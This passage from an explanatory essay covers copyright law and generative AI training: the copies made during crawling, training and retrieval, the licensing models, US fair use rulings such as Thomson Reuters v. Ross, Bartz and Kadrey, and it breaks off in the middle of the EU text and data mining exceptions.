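# Requiring payment or consent for AI training on copyrighted work

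## What copyright controls and which steps of AI training it touches

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from very large collections of text, pictures, sound and video. Copyright covers much of that material, and developers have copied a large part of it from the web without asking. Many authors, publishers and artists want developers to get permission first, or at least to pay. Many developers reply that nobody could reach agreements with the owners of billions of web pages. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, records both positions. The venture capital firm a16z wrote that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. The Association of American Publishers wrote that training without payment compels authors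 to subsidise their own competition.

Copyright gives the owner of a creative work exclusive rights to decide whether others may do certain things with it. In the United States these rights cover reproducing the work, distributing it, performing or displaying it in public, and preparing derivative works such as translations and abridgements. In the European Union, a 2001 directive lets authors authorise or prohibit any reproduction, "temporary or permanent", of all or part of a work. These rights don't cover reading, so a person needs no licence to read an article and learn from it. Developers often compare training with reading for that reason, but a computer must copy an article before it can process it, and the owner controls copying.

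An author gets copyright by writing the work down or recording it. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars its members from making foreign authors register to get protection, although the United States still requires owners of American works to register before they sue. Somebody therefore owns the copyright in almost every web page of any length, but a developer who wants to ask permission has no complete register of owners to consult.

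Copyright protects only the way a work expresses something, so anyone may use its facts, ideas and style. The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union involves an article from a Hungarian news site, which reported on 21 July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Any other newspaper may report Kozsó's plan in the same light style, but it needs permission to copy the article's sentences or follow them so closely that only the words differ. Copyright doesn't protect much of what a developer wants from the article (the facts, the grammar, the way a short news item is put together), but the developer has to copy the protected expression to get it.

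### The copies that training makes

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes the making of a model as a supply chain that runs from creative works through datasets and training to outputs, with legal consequences at each stage. The dolphin article can represent the billions of pages that pass through this chain, though the example is partly hypothetical. The site's operator, Like Company, has sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, who as Advocate General is an independent adviser to the court, found nothing to support the assumption that Google trained on the company's articles.

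The process starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. It requests the article, the site's server sends the file, and the crawler saves a copy. The developer then makes more copies by moving the article between storage systems and adding it to a dataset. The U.S. Copyright Office found that most commenters accepted, or did not dispute, that this stage involves the right of reproduction. One professor offered LAION-5B, a large image dataset, as a counterexample, saying that its makers had collected only text about pictures and had never downloaded the pictures themselves. According to LAION's own documentation, however, the developers downloaded the images and later discarded them, and anyone who uses the dataset has to download them again. Discarding a copy does not undo the act of making it, and large developers often keep their datasets for later projects.

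Developers then filter out duplicates, spam and badly written pages, and each cleaned version of the dataset is another copy of the works that remain. Some also have an existing language model rewrite or expand the texts, which in the United States may also involve the copyright owner's right over derivative works. If the cleaning removes the author's name or the title, a separate US rule against removing such information may apply.

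The developer then converts the article into tokens. A tokeniser replaces each word or piece of a word with a number from a fixed list, turning the article into a row of several hundred numbers. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Google maintains that Gemini does not store copies of articles and instead tokenises its training data and generates new text from probabilities. This argument is weak when applied to the token file, because anyone who has the list can turn the numbers back into the article. The Copyright Office counts conversion into another format as copying, and points out that a copy need not be directly perceivable, as with a JPEG file, which stores a picture as the coefficients of cosine waves. Google's argument is stronger as a claim about what remains after training.

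Training begins with another copy, because the developer has to load the dataset onto fast storage. The model starts as a large set of random numbers called weights and receives the tokens in batches. It predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In the United States, it is debatable whether the batches count as copies, because a copy must last "for a period of more than transitory duration". One appeals court held that software loaded into a computer's memory met that test because it stayed there long enough for a technician to look at it. Another court held that a video buffer failed the test because it kept each fragment for no more than 1.2 seconds. The answer for a training batch depends on the developer's hardware and software, but it may matter little because the developer already holds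 longer-lasting copies of the same article. EU law expressly covers temporary copies but exempts some of them, and Google relies on that exemption. Szpunar's opinion is that using protected works to train a language model involves acts of reproduction.

Hardly anyone denies that developers copy works in the early steps of AI training, so a copyright owner can base a case against training on those copies. The developer's main defence has to be that the law permits the copying.

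Whether the finished weights contain copies of the training works is much more contentious. Nobody can open a model and find the dolphin article stored as readable text. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes and its training images about 80,000, too much to fit into the weights under any compression. The model therefore cannot contain all of those images, but it could still contain some of them. Some models can reproduce particular training examples almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. When researchers gave an image model the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that the expression in such an output can only have come from the model, which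 is "not a magical portal" to some other source. The Copyright Office agrees up to a point. It counts weights as a copy of a work if they have retained substantial protected expression from it, but not otherwise.

Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model itself infringes copyright, partly because the facts before them differed. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US judge called the idea that a language model is itself an infringing derivative work "nonsensical", in a case where the plaintiffs had not alleged that the model could repeat their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, another US judge let a claim proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a model somebody else had trained, because the artists had alleged that the model contained protected elements of their pictures. The English High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy"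 of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the reason was that the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. The law firm Herzog (2025) contrasts that judgment with a German one that treated model weights as an infringing "fixation". The English ruling rests on a finding about what Stable Diffusion stores, so it would not settle a case about a model that had memorised the works in question.

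If a model's weights contain a copy of a protected work, each download of the weights makes another copy. Developers who publish a model openly let anyone download it, and the Copyright Office found that one version of Meta's Llama 3 had been downloaded more than 6 million times in a month. Weights can also be brought into a country where the training did not take place. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew the part of its case about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty still claimed that the model was itself an infringing copy when it entered the country, and a High Court judge gave it permission to appeal on that point in December 2025.

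Copyright can also apply to the last step, the model's output. A model that reports the facts of a news article in its own words takes nothing that copyright covers. If it repeats the article's sentences, its answer is a new copy, whether or not the model's weights also count as one. Models have given users near-exact film stills, recognisable cartoon characters and passages from news stories, and the US Copyright Office considers such outputs likely to infringe.

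### Fetching a page to answer a question

A chatbot can also use an article that wasn't used to train it. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, the system looks up material in response to a user's question and gives the text to the model along with the question. Asked which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys, Anthropic's assistant Claude can write a search query, send it to a search engine, retrieve the full text of the top results and compose an answer from them. Other systems search a database that the developer filled in advance. The system in the paper that introduced the technique searched a copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word passages. Both arrangements make copies, some of them temporary, although a chat system that saves the conversation may save the retrieved text too.

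The dolphin article reached the court after a user asked Gemini to summarise it. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 wide on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins, none of which was in the article. Like Company sues under the EU's press publishers' right, which is related to copyright and covers online uses of press publications. Like copyright, it protects expression but not facts. Szpunar considers retrieval an online use of this kind, but not training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release on the opinion, the publisher's right of reproduction then depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer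 needs the original. Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the dolphin summary did not appear to meet this test. The opinion does not bind the judges, who began their deliberations in November 2026.

Training and retrieval also differ commercially. In training, the article is one of billions, the developer may need it only once, and afterwards nobody can easily say what it contributed. Retrieval uses a particular article at a known moment, so the two sides can count the uses. It also threatens the owner more directly, because the answer may replace a visit to an ad-funded site. Owners can therefore license one use and withhold the other. Australia's Copyright Agency (2025) writes in *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* that licensing considerations differ between training a language model from scratch, retrieval, and fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished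 model on a smaller dataset. The agency already sells companies a licence that lets staff put news articles into the prompts of workplace AI tools. One condition is that the tool's provider does not capture the articles for its own development.

### A right to refuse and a right to be paid

An owner who demands payment may be claiming either of two rights. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) drew the distinction that lawyers still use. The law first decides who holds an entitlement and then how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, and the holder can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take the entitlement without consent by paying "an objectively determined value" set by an organ of the state, even if the holder would have asked for more.

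Copyright's exclusive rights follow the property rule. A remuneration right, which entitles the owner to payment for a use they cannot forbid, follows the liability rule. Where the law lets developers train without permission or payment, the developers hold the entitlement, so the copyright owner cannot sell it to them.

Calabresi and Melamed stressed that most entitlements are mixed. For example, a private buyer needs the homeowner's agreement, but the government can take the house if it pays compensation. Copyright is mixed in the same way. An Australian publisher can refuse to let a rival reprint its article, but it cannot stop a school from copying it. Teachers may copy text from any source, including the open web, under a scheme that entitles the copyright owner to fair compensation.

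According to Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the usual advice is to prefer property rules where bargaining is cheap and an outsider would struggle to set the value, and liability rules where bargaining is expensive and the value is clearer. AI training fits neither description, because bargaining with millions of owners is expensive and nobody knows what one article is worth as training data. *Optional Law in Property* notes that many later articles dispute the advice, denying that property rules are more efficient even when bargaining is cheap. Calabresi and Melamed also consider the distribution of wealth, since whoever starts out with the entitlement starts out richer.

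A licence is a contract or legal permission to use a work. Licences range between the two rules, and some need a collective management organisation (CMO), which licenses many owners' works together, collects the fees and distributes them.

| Type of licence | Who grants it | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One owner, to one developer | Yes | The two parties | Property |
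| Voluntary collective | A CMO, for owners who have joined | Yes, by staying out | The CMO and the developer | Property, though members give up the veto over each deal |
| Extended collective | A CMO, for its members and, by law, for non-members too | Usually, by opting out | The CMO and the developer | Between the two |
| Statutory | The law itself | No | Negotiation, with a tribunal or other public body as fallback | Liability |

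An extended collective licence includes owners who do nothing, so it can cover far more works than a voluntary one, which owners must join, even where every owner is free to leave. A statutory licence also leaves some room for bargaining. The Copyright Agency reports that in Australia commercial agreements now cover most of the uses that statutory licences allow, and both sides negotiate knowing that the Copyright Tribunal will decide if they can't agree.

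A developer has a legal reason to take any licence only if three conditions hold. First, the owner needs a right that no exception removes. An exception may apply even when training copies the work. Szpunar finds that training makes copies but concludes that an EU exception for automated analysis permits it as a rule, and American developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Second, the owner needs a remedy, such as a court order or an award of money, that makes ignoring the right worse for the developer than respecting it. Third, the owner needs proof that the developer used the work, which Like Company did not have for training. The Copyright Agency observes that developers have little incentive to take a licence when nobody can see what they have used and they think the risk of going without one is small.

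## When US law allows training without permission

The United States has no copyright exception written for AI training, so American developers rely on fair use. If a court finds that a copy was fair, the copyright owner can neither forbid it nor charge for it. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for a licence to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the song's publisher had refused. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against the group, because a fair use needs no permission. It follows that a "no AI training" notice on a website does not remove a developer's fair use defence, although it may have other legal effects.

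A court cannot find a use fair on condition that the developer pays a modest fee. A developer that wins on fair use pays nothing. If it loses, the owner has the full exclusive right and whatever remedies the court will grant. The test that decides between these outcomes is short and general. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
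- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value

The factors have no fixed weights, and judges consider them together. Because fair use is a defence, the developer has to prove it. Courts examine different uses of the same work separately, so a judge can find that the copies a developer made for training were fair use but that copies of the same books it kept for other reasons were not, as happened to Anthropic in 2025.

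### The four factors applied to training

Under the purpose factor, courts mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and does not merely replace the original. Developers rely heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which a federal appeals court in New York found it fair for Google to scan more than 20 million books without permission to build a search tool that showed users short snippets. Developers argue that training is similar because it uses texts to extract statistical patterns, not to give people something to read. Copyright owners rely on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol had plainly changed the photograph, but the Supreme Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith because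 Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine to illustrate a story about Prince, which was also a normal use of the photograph.

A lot therefore depends on how a judge describes the purpose of training. A judge can accurately describe training the same model as "learning the patterns of English", which is far from the purpose of a news article, or as "building a product that answers questions about the news", which is close to it. A commercial purpose counts against the developer, though it rarely decides a case.

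The nature of the work usually matters less. Copying novels, songs and pictures is harder to justify than copying technical manuals or legal summaries, because they are closer to the core of what copyright protects.

Courts ask whether the amount taken was reasonable for the purpose, and many also ask how much of the work reached the public. Owners therefore do not automatically win this point, even though developers normally copy whole works. Google copied entire books but showed only snippets. An AI developer that stops its model from repeating long passages can likewise argue that little of each work reaches the public.

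To assess the market effect, a judge must consider what would happen if everybody did what the defendant did. Copyright owners allege three kinds of harm from AI training. A model's output may replace the work, the owner may lose fees for licensing the work as training data, and large numbers of machine-made books or pictures may leave less room in the market for human ones. Courts agree that output that copies and replaces a work is a harm, but they disagree about the other two.

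A company can copy whole works and make money without losing the fair use defence, as a case that did not involve AI training shows. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises an April 2026 decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. UpCodes, a for-profit startup, had posted complete technical standards online. The court thought the company would probably win on fair use, because lawmakers had written the standards into building law and people must be able to read the law. The standards were also factual, and anyone who wanted to comply needed the whole text. The court had too little evidence on market harm and called that factor "equivocal". Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?* objects that the judges rewarded UpCodes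 for its choice of business model.

Three weeks after deciding UpCodes, the Third Circuit issued an order in a pending appeal about AI, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). The order, dated 27 April, gave the two sides fourteen days to explain what effect, if any, the UpCodes decision had on their dispute.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The dispute was about a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions that American lawyers pay to search. The decisions are free of copyright, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which briefly state the points of law in each decision, and link each headnote to the passage it comes from. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit's opinion of 29 September 2026, describes how these headnotes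 became training data.

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a tool that would answer legal questions in plain language. Ross asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Thomson Reuters refused, and Ross turned to a contractor called LegalEase. Its staff wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which they graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. A hypothetical memo on when a tenant can withhold rent might include one passage that answers the question, one that touches on it and one about something else.

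The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passage they marked "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format, and its program learned from them which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question. The finished product searched about ten million court decisions and returned extracts. It generated no text and never showed users the headnotes, so the lawsuit was about training and the copying that led up to it.

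The ruling covers far fewer headnotes than the writers used. An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the questions in the memos and differed significantly from the court decisions. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the district court, compared the texts one by one and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

In 2023 Bibas left fair use to a jury, but in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) he reversed himself and decided it for Thomson Reuters. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, he found that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market favored Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount taken favored Ross. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the amount favored Ross because Bibas looked at what the public could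 see, and Ross's results showed no headnotes.

Ross's supporters thought Bibas had deliberately misread the earlier cases. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag complained that Bibas barely explained why Ross differed from Google Books and from a plagiarism checker that had stored students' essays, when the copying in all three cases was hidden from the public. Sag then joined four other law professors in a brief to the Third Circuit that defended training as fair use, which one of them described in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (Tushnet, 2025). Ross told the appeal judges that its use was "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Companies with newer legal research tools also backed Ross, arguing in the *Brief of Amici Curiae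 Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) that Bibas should not have decided market harm without a trial and that he gave it too much weight.

The three appeal judges affirmed the ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the headnotes were original enough for protection and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. She reasoned that Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices and won some law firms over from Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search function.

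Ross's best argument was that users never saw the headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's answer. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training was an "intermediate step" that arguably made the use slightly different, but she focused on the product Ross was building and called the use "minimally transformative at best". Other copyright owners may find this the most useful part of the ruling, because nearly every developer can describe training as an intermediate step.

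The decision that copyright protects the headnotes is also disputed. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language, and there are a limited number of ways to state a rule of law accurately in a sentence or two. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression when the idea can hardly be put any other way. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group that promotes wide access to authors' work, contends that the judges got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Montgomery-Reeves replied to this kind of objection by pointing to the editors' choices about which legal issue to cover, which facts to include and how to word the point. The issue will matter less in a case about novels, because nobody doubts that copyright protects them.

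The Third Circuit held only that one company's use of 2,243 headnotes to build a rival search tool wasn't fair use. TechSpot's headline was broader, saying the court had ruled that training on "someone else's editorial work" isn't fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, although copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system was non-generative, that the headnotes were relatively uncreative and that the two products competed more directly than those in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

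Not all of those differences help chatbot developers. A novel has stronger protection than a headnote, so the nature of the work would favor the owner. But a general chatbot does far more than any single work it was trained on, and its developer can describe a purpose much further from the original than Ross could. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, is more pessimistic about the developers' position in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The ruling seems most dangerous to a developer that trains on a publisher's work to offer that publisher's customers the same service. It gives much less guidance on a model that learned grammar from the same pages and uses it to write computer code.

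### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in California had already ruled on generative AI, within two days of each other in June 2025. Both cases concerned books, and both judges found that the training at issue was fair use, but they disagreed on most other important questions.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, kept them in a permanent central collection and used some of them for training. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books.

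Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from how Anthropic collected the books. He found the training highly transformative, comparing the model to an aspiring writer who studies books in order to produce something different. He also excused the scanning of printed books, since Anthropic had paid for each one and replaced it with a single digital copy that it did not pass on. But Anthropic had also acquired pirated books without paying, to build a library it could keep, and Alsup held that a later fair use of some copies did not excuse acquiring them this way. He doubted that any developer could justify downloading pirated books that it could have bought. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

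In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta, too, had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Unlike Alsup, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat the piracy as a separate use, because he thought the downloading should be judged by its purpose, which was to train a model. The piracy could still matter, for example if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate libraries survive, but the authors had no evidence of that. He left open a separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of the books to other people while downloading them.

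A developer that downloads a pirated novel, trains on it and deletes it has a reasonable chance of winning under Chhabria's approach and a poor one under Alsup's. Alsup's approach gives developers a strong reason to buy one copy of each book, but the author gets only the price of a book, perhaps second-hand, and nothing for the training.

The rulings on the four factors were as follows. The column for *Ross* gives the district court's findings.

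| Factor | *Ross* | *Bartz*, training copies | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For the owner | For the developer | For the developer |
| Nature of the work | For the developer | For the owners | For the owners |
| Amount taken | For the developer | For the developer | For the developer |
| Market effect | For the owner | For the developer | For the developer, on the evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Fair |

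In all three cases, purpose and market effect favored the winner, while the nature of the work favored the loser and so cannot have mattered much. Thomson Reuters won its case despite losing on the amount taken, which suggests that copying whole works will seldom defeat a developer whose product doesn't show them to the public.

### Market dilution

Chhabria ruled for Meta reluctantly. He wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors had made the wrong arguments. He thought their strongest argument would have been market dilution. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones. Even if none of these copies a sentence from an earlier book, together they could take sales and attention from the writers whose books were used in training. He doubted that this would hurt Agatha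 Christie's sales much, but thought it might prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

The authors had barely raised the point and had no useful evidence for it. Meta's expert compared sales before and after the release of a Llama model and found no effect. Experts also tried to make Llama repeat the authors' books and got no more than about 50 words from any of them, so Llama could not directly replace the books. Chhabria's ruling applied only to the thirteen authors, and he more or less invited others to bring better evidence.

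Alsup had rejected the same idea two days earlier. He said the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce many competing books, and that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria replied that using books to teach children is nothing like using them to build a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort.

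One argument for Alsup's view is that copyright doesn't protect style, so anyone may write a spy novel in the style of John le Carré. If the new novel infringes nothing when a person writes it, it seems odd to count its sales as a harm to le Carré merely because a machine helped. An earlier decision by the federal appeals court for the same region, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), also supports this view. Accolade, a games company, copied Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. Its games then competed with Sega's, but the court still found the copying fair because Accolade had copied the code to reach the unprotected technical requirements in it.

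Chhabria's supporters can point to the statute, in which Congress told judges to consider the "effect of the use" on the potential market for a work. Training is the use, so if a developer copies a novel to build a model that shrinks the market for novels, that shrinkage is an effect of the copying, whether or not the model's output infringes. Sega is also a weak comparison in scale, because Accolade added a handful of games to a market, while a language model may multiply the number of books for sale.

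Proof may be the bigger obstacle, because an author would have to show that sales fell, that AI output was why, and that the harm came from copying protected books. A model trained only on old and licensed books could also write romance novels. If it wrote them nearly as well, most of the damage would happen without infringement, and it would be hard to blame the copying. An author's best evidence would be a comparison between two versions of a model, one trained with the disputed genre and one without, but only the developer is in a good position to make it. But the developer has to prove fair use, so a judge who accepts dilution as a harm could ask the developer to show that the dilution is small.

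The dilution argument is also stronger for some kinds of work than others. Similar generated work can easily replace stock photographs, background music and genre fiction, but a reader who wants a particular author's memoir won't accept a generated one.

### The circularity argument

Copyright owners argue that training without a licence harms them because they lose the licence fee. Developers reply that this argument is circular. They say they owe a fee only if the use is unfair, so a court can't use the missing fee to show that the use is unfair.

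If the licence fee is the only harm in the case, it cannot help a court decide whether training is fair, because developers owe the fee only if training is unfair. A court that ruled for developers could say the owner had lost nothing, and a court that ruled for the owner could cite the unpaid fee as the loss. Developers add that an owner could ask any parodist, critic or quoting scholar for a fee, so counting unpaid fees as harm would turn the market factor against all of them.

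The best reply for owners is that ordinary lost sales also depend on a legal right. People buy a novel partly because the law stops others from copying it for them, yet courts still count a publisher's losses from a pirate edition. On this view, a lost licence fee should count if the owner would normally expect to earn money from that kind of use. An appeals court in New York took this view in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), about an oil company whose researchers photocopied articles from scientific journals. It counted lost licence fees, but only for markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up an agency to license photocopying, so they could reasonably expect to be paid. In AI, owners can point to developers that have bought licences for news archives, pictures and books.

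Licensing deals show that some owners and developers can agree on a price, but they do not show that the developer would have owed anything without a contract. The developer may be paying for access to material behind a paywall, for clean and well-labelled files, for use in retrieval or to avoid a lawsuit, and a contract often covers several of these at once. The deals are more useful for testing the developers' claim that nobody could license training data at all. If an owner offers a workable licence for an entire large archive, a developer cannot justify copying that archive by saying that bargaining was impossible.

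Courts have dealt with this circularity in different ways. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. Chhabria refused to count lost fees for a transformative use, because otherwise the owner would win on market effect in every case. Judge Eumi Lee faced the question early in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics. In March 2025 she declined to treat the loss of a licensing market as a reason for an immediate order against Anthropic, noting that the publishers were asking her to define such a market before any court had settled whether training was fair use.

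Bibas reached the opposite conclusion in *Ross*. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that he had at first wondered whether Thomson Reuters ever meant to license its headnotes for AI training, and had left the market question to a jury partly for that reason. In 2025 he held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough. Thomson Reuters had refused to give Ross a license, so it is strange to say that it lost Ross's fee. It lost the power to decide whether a rival could use its work, or to sell the work to someone else as training data. That is a loss only if the exclusive right extends to training, so this argument is circular too.

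The Third Circuit's result does not depend on solving this problem. In her opening summary, Montgomery-Reeves writes that the use was unfair because it competed with Westlaw and had a highly similar purpose. Both reasons would hold even if no one had ever sold a headnote as training data. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the oral argument on the same two matters, whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

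The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Chhabria excluded licence fees because he had already found Meta's use transformative, and Bibas counted them after finding that Ross's was not. If judges first decide whether a use is transformative, on grounds unrelated to fees, they can avoid the circular reasoning of counting lost fees as harm before deciding whether any were owed. But lost fees then almost never change the result, because they count mainly against developers who are already losing.

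### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and registers copyrights, took a position closer to that of copyright owners in its May 2025 report on AI training. It considered noncommercial research likely to be fair use if the model cannot reproduce parts of the works. It thought fair use was unlikely to cover copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate content that competes with them, when licences are reasonably available. It placed many other uses in between.

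The Copyright Office accepted the market dilution argument about six weeks before Judge Chhabria did, while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". It relied on the statute's broad wording and on the speed and scale at which models produce material. Its position on piracy fell between those of the two California judges. It thought that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh against a developer without deciding the case. It was sceptical of the comparison with human learning, because people remember what they read imperfectly, while a computer starts with a perfect copy. It also thought that retrieval was less likely than training to be transformative when the system summarises a news article it has just fetched.

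In response to the circularity argument, the US Copyright Office said that unlicensed training should count as market harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. If licensing turns out to be impossible for some kinds of work, there is no market to damage, and the market-harm factor may favour the developer. This gives owners a reason to organise, since each working licence scheme would strengthen their position in court. Developers say the reasoning is still circular, because it lets owners create a right to payment by offering to sell licences.

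The Copyright Office's report does not bind judges, and its standing is a little uncertain. The Office released it as a "pre-publication" version on 9 May 2025, and the White House dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Neither event affects the quality of the report's reasoning, which judges may still adopt.

In September 2026, Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement about AI, hoping it would help the fair use defence. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters told the judges the statement did not support Ross. The department is not a party to the case, which Ross lost. Its views on copyright carry political weight and may persuade a judge, but they are no more binding than those of the Copyright Office.

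### Rehearing and the pending cases

Ross's lawyers said in early October that they would ask all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, and Thomson Reuters did not oppose their request for extra time until 3 November, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross then filed its petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". Appeals courts grant few such petitions, and this one still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026. Ross has also announced that it plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). The Supreme Court chooses its cases and often waits until appeals courts have disagreed.

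For now, the Third Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region. Most of the large suits against AI developers are in California and New York, where judges may follow the ruling, distinguish it from their own cases or disagree with it.

*In re OpenAI*, the biggest group of cases in New York, combines suits by the New York Times, other newspapers and many authors before Judge Sidney Stein. It raises questions that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not address. The Times alleges that ChatGPT has repeated its articles nearly word for word, and a newspaper can argue that an answer built from its reporting replaces a visit to its site. In October 2025 Stein let the authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their novels infringe copyright, without deciding fair use. A New York court must follow *Texaco*, so it may give lost licence fees more weight than Alsup or Chhabria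 did.

*Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' case, concerns song lyrics, a different kind of work. Lyrics are short and highly creative, websites already pay to display them, and a model can easily reproduce them in full. If Claude gives a user the words of a song, the publishers can point to the existing market for displaying lyrics, so they don't need to rely on market dilution or lost fees for training data. Anthropic argues that such outputs are rare and that training on lyrics serves a much broader purpose than showing people the words.

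## When other countries allow training without permission

An American developer may learn only after a lawsuit whether its copying was fair use. Most other countries list in a statute the uses that need no permission, with conditions that a developer can read before copying. Several have added a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which lets people copy works for automated analysis without a licence. Legislators mostly had research in mind, such as searching thousands of medical papers for links between a drug and a side effect. Courts now have to decide how these rules apply to generative AI.

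### The EU's two mining exceptions

The European Union created two exceptions for text and data mining in a 2019 directive, which each member state had to write into its own law. Both define mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums mine works for scientific research. A research organisation can be a university or an institute that either makes no profit or puts all its profit back into research. It doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Researchers need lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription, and may store their copies securely to check their findings later. Owners can't opt out, and a contract term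 that forbids this mining is unenforceable.

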